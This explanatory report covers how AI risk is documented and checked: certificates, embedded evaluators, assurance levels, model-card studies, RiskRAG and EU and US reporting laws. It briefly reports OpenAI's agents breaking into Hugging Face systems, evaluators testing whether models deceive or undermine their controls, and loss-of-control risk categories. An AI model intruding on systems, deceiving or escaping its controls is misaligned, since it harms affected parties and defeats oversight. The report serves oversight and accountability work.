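| Holder and scope | The Irish subsidiary; development and operation of the applicant-ranking service at the Dublin office |
| Issuing body | Example Certification Ltd, accredited by the Irish National Accreditation Board to certify AI management systems |
| Dates | Issued 10 February 2026; expires 9 February 2029; next yearly audit due by February 2027 |
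| Exclusions | The language model, which another company trains; the interview chatbot launched in June 2026 |
| Check it | Certificate number, with a link to its page in the issuing body's public register |
| Relevant risks | Supports the entries on complaints and software changes; provides no test results on bias |

Accreditation matters because anyone can issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, and since 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has set out the requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The scope and exclusions help prevent buyers from assuming that a certificate covers all of a company's products, a mistake GitHub's customers could have made when the company's certificates did not cover Copilot. In this example, a buyer who mainly wants the interview chatbot would learn that the certificate does not cover it.

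Certificates don't usually include the information in the last row, but a risk report should. The writer must use this row to link the certificate to particular risk scenarios, as in a mitigation entry. A certificate that isn't relevant to any of them may still matter for a contract, but it should not make the product look safer.

### Reviewers inside the companies

Certification bodies and accountants need criteria written in advance, but there is no accepted list of requirements that would show the most capable models to be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and see unpublished material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the evaluators examine this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Attestation under STREAM works similarly, but usually covers a single missing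 detail.

METR has the widest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

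| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | Find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Time | Open-ended, as far as announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and data; conversations with approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
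| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's rules on conversations show how much such terms can matter. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. When an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new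 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The other two assessors at OpenAI have narrower or less independent roles. METR will first look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like technical help than an audit.

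In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access, and critics argue that the company has since retreated. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as many readers would expect an auditor to do.

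Short visits limit what even skilled reviewers can find. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had six days on site in total. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

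Redactions can weaken a review based on much better access. For its November study of how fast Anthropic was speeding up AI development, METR analysed about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that this work was separate from the embedded programme. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where they still have to trust METR's judgement.

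A risk report that cites an outside review should state which of the reviewer's requests for access the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish its access requests and OpenAI's answers, and to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also send its full findings, including the parts the public cannot read, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company.

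### Compulsory audits and levels of assurance

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these reviewers voluntarily, although both had pledged to accept independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and reporting duties begin earlier.

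A yearly audit could mean a week of reading documents or months of testing. Accountants describe part of this difference with two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do relatively little work and report that they found nothing to suggest the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do much more testing and can state that the company's statement is correct in all important respects.

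*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. This level would suit an international treaty, where each side may suspect the other of cheating, but it would require access that no company has announced so far.

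CNA reports that Anthropic is developing its own three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third, currently METR, also get employee-like access. The tiers define what evaluators may do, not how sure they can be of their conclusions, which is what assurance levels grade. An evaluator could have excellent access and still learn little in three days, so a template needs separate fields for access and assurance.

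### How much a certificate is worth

Certificates are most useful to buyers with little time. A school choosing between twenty products cannot read all their evaluations, but it can look up their certificates in an afternoon. A specialist has already spent days with each company's staff and records, and every customer can use the result.

How much the buyer learns depends on how easily careless companies get certified. Suppose half of all vendors are careful and 90% of those hold a certificate. The table gives the chance that a vendor is careful in two invented markets:

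| Share of careless vendors with a certificate | Chance that a certified vendor is careful | Chance that an uncertified vendor is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

Holding the easy certificate raises the chance only from 50% to 60%, but lacking it lowers the chance to 20%. Buyers should therefore not take an easy certificate as proof of quality, but they can question companies that lack one more closely. This would be unfair to small companies that are careful but cannot afford the audit.

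Critics object that certificates cover too little. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management and SOC 2 mainly covers security, while buyers may worry most about wrong answers or bias. Defenders can reply that narrow claims are easier to check and that poor security is itself a serious AI risk. Both points are fair, and stating each certificate's scope resolves most of the disagreement, because the harm comes mainly from readers who think a certificate covers more than it does.

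Payment is a harder problem to fix, because certified companies normally choose and pay their certifiers, and a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Accreditation and certifiers' concern for their reputations help, but they don't remove this incentive. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had previously chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered.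 The results also may not carry over to AI, because misalignment is harder to measure than smoke.

Anthropic seems to accept the objection. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which gives Accenture a large interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot at OpenAI. But both need the companies' permission to see anything, and METR has used free access to their models for its research, so an unpaid reviewer can fear losing access as much as a paid one fears losing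 its fee.

Certificates also go out of date quickly because AI products change so often. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years with yearly checks, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. A certificate for a management system ages more slowly than a test result, because the procedures can stay the same when the model changes, but those procedures may be too weak for a more capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approached this problem by assessing companies instead of individual models, in an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically, whether or not a company had released anything new. The AI Act will instead require a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. A template can combine the two approaches by adding an expiry date to the list of invalidating changes that Staufer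 and colleagues want for test results.

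## Who fills in the template, and from what

A developer and an outside analyst can fill in the same template for the same product and produce very different reports. The developer can look up the training data, failed tests and customer complaints. The analyst has to work from published documents, but has no commercial interest in making the product look safe.

### Developers, outsiders and joint reports

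Sherman and Eisenberg think the writer's relationship with the developer may influence a profile more than anything else. As outsiders, they were free to include facts that might embarrass a developer, such as the class action over GitHub Copilot. They doubt that developers can impartially judge the explainability and transparency of their own products, partly because that category covers how open the developer has been. But they concede that developers know more about the risks specific to their systems and have test details that outsiders never see. For example, someone at GitHub could have quickly told Credo AI whether the filter for copied code was on by default.

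In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored them on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant the source had nothing on the subject, and 3 meant it had enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

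The method probably widened the gap, because the researchers found outsiders' studies by searching for each subject but scored developers' reports on all seven subjects, including any the developer had ignored. A study found by searching for bias was likely to describe bias in detail. Like STREAM grades, the scores measure the detail of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

Outsiders did not do better on everything. They can test a model for bias, but no test will show who labelled its data or what those workers earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered this kind of work, and outsiders published almost nothing on it. Developers also know how much energy they use, and some used to publish the figure. Their average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Those quarters include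 only four and 11 models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. One of the ten people they interviewed at developers said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said companies often run such evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect the business directly or are compulsory.

A joint report can combine the developer's knowledge with the outsider's freedom, but only if readers can see who wrote each part. If the developer can edit the outsider's sections, the report may have the same omissions as one the developer wrote alone, while looking independent. One sensible division of the work would be:

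| Part of the report | Who drafts it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, energy use and working conditions | Developer | Outsider with access to the records |
| Risk scenarios | Outsider, from incidents and similar products | Developer, who adds risks that only its staff know about |
| Mitigations | Developer | Outsider, who tests whether they work |
| The developer's openness | Outsider | Developer, who may correct facts but not opinions |

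Where the two disagree, the report should print both views.

### What developers write when nobody makes them

*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) notes that Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models, encouraged them to upload a model card but did not require one.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to find out which sections the developers had filled in:

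| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers already know their training settings, so that section is easy to write. Describing limitations is harder because they have to imagine failures and admit to them. Hugging Face's research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the completed limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. Disclaimers may protect developers, but they give readers little information about what could go wrong.

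By July 2024 the site had far more cards, but few covered risks. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards and found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects in 64,116 of them (14%). Those cards contained only 2,672 different risk texts, and the other 96% were exact duplicates.

Some of this copying is reasonable. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) point out in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that the card of a derivative model often extends the card of the model it came from. If a developer only compresses a model to run on a laptop, most of the original warnings still apply. But a developer who trains the same model further on patients' records creates a new privacy risk that the copied text will not cover.

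Smaller studies found similar gaps. In a sample of 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% described the model's architecture but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand how the model works. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared five cards that earlier researchers had praised with five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a model can become popular without a risk assessment.

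### Evidence outside the card

A developer who leaves a section of the card blank may have published the information elsewhere. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) audited 26 models that can write code. They looked for evidence on 20 subjects related to ethical sourcing, such as licensing, privacy, energy use and workers' pay. For each document and subject, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions and had to quote a passage to support every yes. The first question was whether the document mentioned the subject, and the last was whether it contained something an outsider could verify, such as a figure or a link.

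The cards alone had no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and subject. When the researchers followed the cards' links to technical papers, dataset descriptions and other documents, that share fell to 34% and the average score rose from 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5. IBM's two Granite models rose from joint ninth place to joint second once the researchers counted other organisations' descriptions of the datasets IBM had used.

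Some of the remaining gaps hardly matter. For example, few buyers of a coding tool will look up philosophy and religion, one of the 20 subjects. The lack of evidence on fair wages is more serious. None of the 26 cards had any, and 73% of the models still had none after the researchers followed the links.

Links can also lead to the wrong facts. The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that reports emissions for two smaller versions but not for the 15B version, yet the audit gave the 15B version full marks for emissions. The cards for two of Alibaba's Qwen models link to pages that now describe later models. For Code Llama, Meta's card gives emissions of 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and its paper gives 228.55 tonnes, because the card covers nine models and the paper covers 12. A risk report should therefore state exactly which model and version each figure covers.

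### How RiskRAG drafts a report

Writing model cards by hand is slow. A Hugging Face employee on Liang and colleagues' team wrote cards for 42 popular models and spent about 40 minutes on each. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. At 40 minutes each, writing cards for all of them would take about 65,000 hours.

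Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to do much of this work. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes from them. RiskRAG starts with a description of the model and goes through five steps:

1. **Retrieve.** RiskRAG converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the 2,672 cards with different risk texts and for 649 records of real harm or failure from the AI Incident Database. It then measures how similar two embeddings *a* and *b* are with the formula *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and selects the closest cards and incidents. For a chatbot, these might include an incident in which ChatGPT produced nonsense.
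2. **Filter and adapt.** OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the retrieved text into short statements of risk, drops those that do not apply and adjusts the rest. For instance, a warning that a model underrepresents cultures that do not use English becomes a warning about cultures that do not use Chinese, if the model learned from Chinese text.
3. **Tie to uses.** A second tool suggests realistic uses of the model, and RiskRAG keeps the four most likely. It then matches each risk to the uses it affects, such as unfair recruitment decisions to a service that matches applicants with jobs.
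4. **Add mitigations.** RiskRAG takes these from the cards of similar models and links each one to the risks it addresses. For a model that makes inappropriate suggestions, it might propose a filter on the output.
5. **Rank.** Risks that affect more of the four uses go higher on the list, as do risks that have already caused harm in the incident records.

The mitigations are only suggestions, because they come from other developers' cards. If a developer publishes the draft without editing it, readers may think the mitigations are in place.

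The ranking ignores probability and does not directly account for severity, so a minor nuisance that affects all four uses could rank above a disaster that affects one. The incident records only partly correct this, because they contain only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. Rao and colleagues present the ranking as a simple first attempt.

### Testing the retrieval step

To test whether RiskRAG finds the right risks, the researchers took the most downloaded 10% of the 2,672 cards and kept the 215 that contained usable risks. They gave RiskRAG only each model's description, then compared the risks it retrieved with those the developer had listed. Another language model judged whether two differently worded risks meant the same thing.

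Recall is the share of the developer's listed risks that RiskRAG found. Precision is the share of RiskRAG's risks that matched one on the developer's list. With the retrieval method that the researchers chose for their later studies, the results were:

| Similar cards retrieved | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Suppose a developer lists ten risks on a card and these averages hold for it. With five similar cards, RiskRAG would find about seven of the ten, along with 15 risks that are not on the list. With 15 similar cards, it would find about eight, along with 44 that are not on the list, so the developer would have to read 29 more unmatched risks to gain less than one match.

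Some of those 44 risks may be real, since the test compared them only with the developer's own card, which may be incomplete. For Google's flan-t5-large, a language model, the card listed biased training data and harmful or explicit content. RiskRAG added false statements, malicious use and poor performance in unsupported languages, which are also real risks of such a model. If half of the 44 were real risks that the developer had left out, the true precision would be about 58% instead of 15%. Calculating the true figure would require a complete list of the model's risks.

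Recall depends on the same incomplete cards, so it measures RiskRAG's ability to find the risks that developers disclosed, but not those they left out.

The test also stopped before RiskRAG had finished removing irrelevant risks, so finished reports should be more precise. Three of the researchers rated the relevance of the risks for eight models at 4.75 out of 5 on average, but they were judging their own tool. They also found clear errors. For example, RiskRAG warned that one model might create misleading images, although it could only read images. The team's experiments with users tested how people respond to the reports, not whether the listed risks are correct.

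### Whether automation reduces copying

RiskRAG could help with the 86% of cards that do not mention risks, because even an imperfect draft gives the developer something to correct. It may not reduce copying, because it draws on the same 2,672 texts that developers have been copying, and GPT-4o rewords them. Two reports could contain the same warnings in different words, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. If developers published these drafts on Hugging Face, later versions of RiskRAG could retrieve them as new evidence. The incident records reduce this danger because they come from outside the cards.

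Identical wording is harmless if the facts behind it are specific to the model. Liang and colleagues found that software had written 85% of the sections on environmental impact, using the same standard text. But the software could also track the emissions from each model's training, so the same sentence gave readers a different figure for each model. RiskRAG infers a model's risks from similar models without measuring anything about the model itself, much as Credo AI estimated Codex's energy use from LLaMA's.

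Toma and colleagues gave a language model the files and papers for 48 popular models and had it write complete cards. About 54% of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had an error in only one section. The language model was less consistent on caveats and recommendations, which require judgement. The quality of a card depended most on whether the model had a paper. CardGen, an earlier system that *MetaGAI* (2026) credits with making documentation more complete, also relied on papers and code repositories. These tools therefore work best for models that are already well documented, and many models on Hugging Face have no paper.

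Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Toma and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models are now old, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. They are also good enough to check other people's documentation. In the ES-Trace audit, the language model gave the same score as a human annotator 69% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. AI agents can also run tests on the model itself, which gives the report new evidence instead of reworded warnings. However, if a company never published what it paid its data labellers, no language model can work it out.

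A template can limit the damage from automated drafting by requiring a source for every risk. The developer would mark each risk as found in a test of this version, carried over from a named parent model's warnings, or suggested by software and not checked by anyone.

### Keeping the report up to date

Sherman and Eisenberg wanted the owner of a profile to keep checking it against reports of real incidents. An incident that matches a listed scenario supports the original assessment. If an incident matches none of them, the profile has a gap, and the owner might then need to order another evaluation, add a mitigation or retrain the model.

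This is more likely to happen if the report, like a test result or a certificate, has an expiry date and a list of changes that trigger a review. For the accounting firm's invoice assistant, the upkeep fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product version | Invoice assistant 4.2 |
| Underlying model | Exact name and version, with a link to its own report |
| Report version | 4.2.1, dated 1 June, with a list of changes since 4.2.0 |
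| Review after | A new underlying model, access to new files or tools, a failed mitigation, or an incident outside the listed scenarios |
| Review by | 1 December, even if none of these has happened |
| Status of each blank field | Not measured, withheld, not applicable or published elsewhere, with a reason or link |

The list of changes should include anything the developer has stopped reporting. The papers on the first two generations of OLMo, a family of openly published language models, report emissions from training, but the paper on the third does not. Xu and colleagues noticed this only because they read the papers. None of the cards included emissions, so comparing them would not have revealed the change.

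Software could find such omissions if developers published the fields in a machine-readable format. One such format is the AI bill of materials, a structured list of a model's components, datasets, licences and documentation. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from the software security group OWASP to generate one for each of their 97,940 models. Every list had all the fields that the format requires, but those cover little more than the basic structure and the model's identity. Information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often sparse or missing.

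Some of that information may exist elsewhere. The OWASP tool found the technical paper for one OLMo 2 model but recorded the model's energy use as missing, although the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for the initial training. Hugging Face has a machine-readable field for emissions, but all 26 developers' cards in the ES-Trace audit omitted it, even when a paper gave the number. A developer could copy the number from the paper into the field in a minute or two.

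Machine-readable fields also make it easy to score reports by how many fields the developer has filled in, but such a score would give full credit to 24 cards with the same copied paragraph about bias. Counting only the entries that cite evidence about the specific product and version would be more useful.

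## Reporting templates set by governments

Governments have begun to require information that developers might otherwise leave out of a risk report, such as a model's energy use or the conditions under which outsiders tested it. The European Union and California already have rules for the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary scheme. Most of these schemes list what a developer must report but don't provide a form for it.

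### The European Union's documentation form

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to demonstrate their compliance.

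The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is the closest thing to a true template in any of these regimes. Developers may use a different layout as long as they record all the information the form requires. The first fields cover the developer's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates and any earlier model it derives from. Others cover architecture and size, inputs and outputs, licences, intended or forbidden uses, the training process, the training data and energy use. Recommended lengths range from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the stages of training.

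Crosses beside each field show which of three readers may see the answer: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own products. For example, the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while the other two get only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. The companies receive the fields marked for them automatically. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office and national authorities must request their fields and give a legal reason.

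The form's energy field is a good example of how to handle missing information. Developers enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. If a supplier of computing power has not provided the data, they may write "N/A" but should state what kind of information is missing. Only the authorities see the answer, and only on request. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form, so it does little for outside researchers, who have seen public reporting of energy use decline.

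The form mainly describes the model. It has no section for risk scenarios, test results or certificates. A hospital software company could learn from it a model's maximum image size and the uses its developer forbids, but not how often the model misreads a scan.

### The Model Report

The Code puts risks in a separate document, the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office. It covers only models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable and widely used that they could cause harm on a large scale. Every signatory with such a model must consider four risks:

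- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

*AI Act Documents* reproduces the full list of contents, which begins with a description of the model, including its training, expected uses, versions and the principles it should follow. The developer must then justify its decision that the risks are acceptable, explain how it made that decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement addresses the problem METR found in Anthropic's August report. A developer whose model is safe only because it lacks certain abilities would have to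 name the abilities that would change the conclusion.

The section on risks and evaluations requires much of the same information as STREAM. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human scores, where applicable. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and external testers had, which most of the reports graded for *Audit Cards* left out. For mitigations, the developer must list every safety measure with its limitations and explain how the developer protects the model from theft. It must also outline its development plans for the model over the next six months.

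The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. STREAM asks for only one example, so a developer could choose a flattering one. Random selection prevents that, but five samples can still miss a serious problem. If 10% of a model's answers reveal one, the chance that none of the five shows it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

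The EU's fixed form has no section on risk. The Code specifies the contents of the risk report in detail, but sets no fixed layout and no common unit for risk. Suppose three developers assess the danger of a cyberattack. The first calls the risk "moderate", the second "unlikely, with high impact", and the third estimates a yearly probability of 1% to 2% and damage of €1 billion to €5 billion. The Code allows all three formats. The AI Office could calculate an expected loss only for the third, of between €10 million and €100 million a year, so nobody could tell which risk is largest.

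Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must update any report sooner if something such as a serious incident or access to new tools seriously undermines the original justification. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes.

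### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a shorter document for a wider audience. The law covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, sets out what the developer must publish on its website when it releases a new or substantially modified model:

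- its web address and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their own safety framework. The law does not specify how long these summaries should be, so two developers that ran the same tests might both comply even if one published a paragraph and the other 200 pages.

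The California legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but the law does not specify headings, order or units. Developers may put the information in a system card, and the law encourages but does not require them to follow industry best practice. This saves companies from writing a second document, but it also preserves the differences in format that make system cards hard to compare.

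Most details about mitigations belong in another document, the frontier AI framework, which large developers must publish and then review at least once a year. It describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors and cybersecurity. The framework covers all the company's frontier models, so readers can learn which safeguards protect a particular model only if the transparency report mentions them.

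SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, in a way that excludes harms such as biased recruitment. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

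California's list of risks overlaps only partly with the EU's. The EU's category of cyber offence includes attacks by people using a model's help, while California's covers attacks in which the model acts without meaningful oversight. California has no direct equivalent of the EU's category of harmful manipulation. SB 53 names extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, which are not separate categories in the Code. A developer therefore could not use the same risk list in both jurisdictions without changes.

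### New York, Illinois and the Hiroshima framework

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Illinois's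 SB 315 mainly adds a compulsory annual audit, starting in 2028.

The OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in 2025 so that organisations could report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The framework is named after a process that the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Organisations fill in a questionnaire with sections on identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers, and the first round produced 25 reports.

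Everyone who takes part in the Hiroshima process answers the same questions in public, so readers can compare two companies' answers, which neither SB 53 nor the Model Report makes easy. But the questions are about organisations rather than particular products, so a company might describe an excellent procedure for testing its models without revealing how any model performed. Management-system certificates have the same limitation, but they involve an auditor, while no auditor checks the Hiroshima answers.

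### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the EU's Model Documentation Form because that form mainly describes the model. "At launch" means when the developer releases the model or places it on the market.

| | EU Model Report | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Systemic risks, with estimates and reasons for accepting them; AI Office, at launch; public summary where necessary | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments; public, at launch. Internal-use summary; state only, normally every three months | Approach to catastrophic risk; public framework, from 2027. Report on internal use; state | Approach to catastrophic risk; public framework, from 2027 | How the organisation identifies risks; public, voluntary |
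| Mitigations | Every safety and security measure, with limits of the safety measures; AI Office, at launch; public summary where necessary | General approach; public framework, reviewed yearly. Other steps taken for the model; public, at launch | General approach; public framework. Safeguards for internal use; state | General approach; public framework | How the organisation manages risks; public, voluntary |
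| Evaluations | All relevant results, methods and random samples; AI Office, at launch | Summary of results and outsiders' involvement; public, at launch | Approach to assessing models; public framework | Approach to assessing models; public framework | How the organisation tests its systems; public, voluntary |
| Certifications | No certificate; available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers; AI Office, at launch | No certificate; approach to using recognised standards; public framework | No compulsory annual audit | Independent audit every year, from 2028 | No certificate; use of international standards; public, voluntary |
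| Fixed format | No | No | No | No | Yes, a common questionnaire |

The five regimes cover certifications least well. None includes the details a buyer would need to check a certificate, such as its scope, exclusions and expiry date. The CE marking on high-risk systems comes under a different part of European law, and a Model Report does not show whether a product carries it.

The EU comes closest to requiring the four parts of Sherman and Eisenberg's AI Risk Profile in one document, the Model Report. But the Risk Profile is meant for both buyers and regulators, while the full Model Report goes only to the regulator.

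### What the public sees

Under the Code, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer that thinks publication unnecessary could publish nothing, and outsiders would struggle to dispute that judgment without knowing what is in the report.

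California requires developers to publish their transparency reports and frameworks, but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must keep the original for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so readers can tell that something is missing.

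Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with anonymous and combined figures. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn whether they are thorough.

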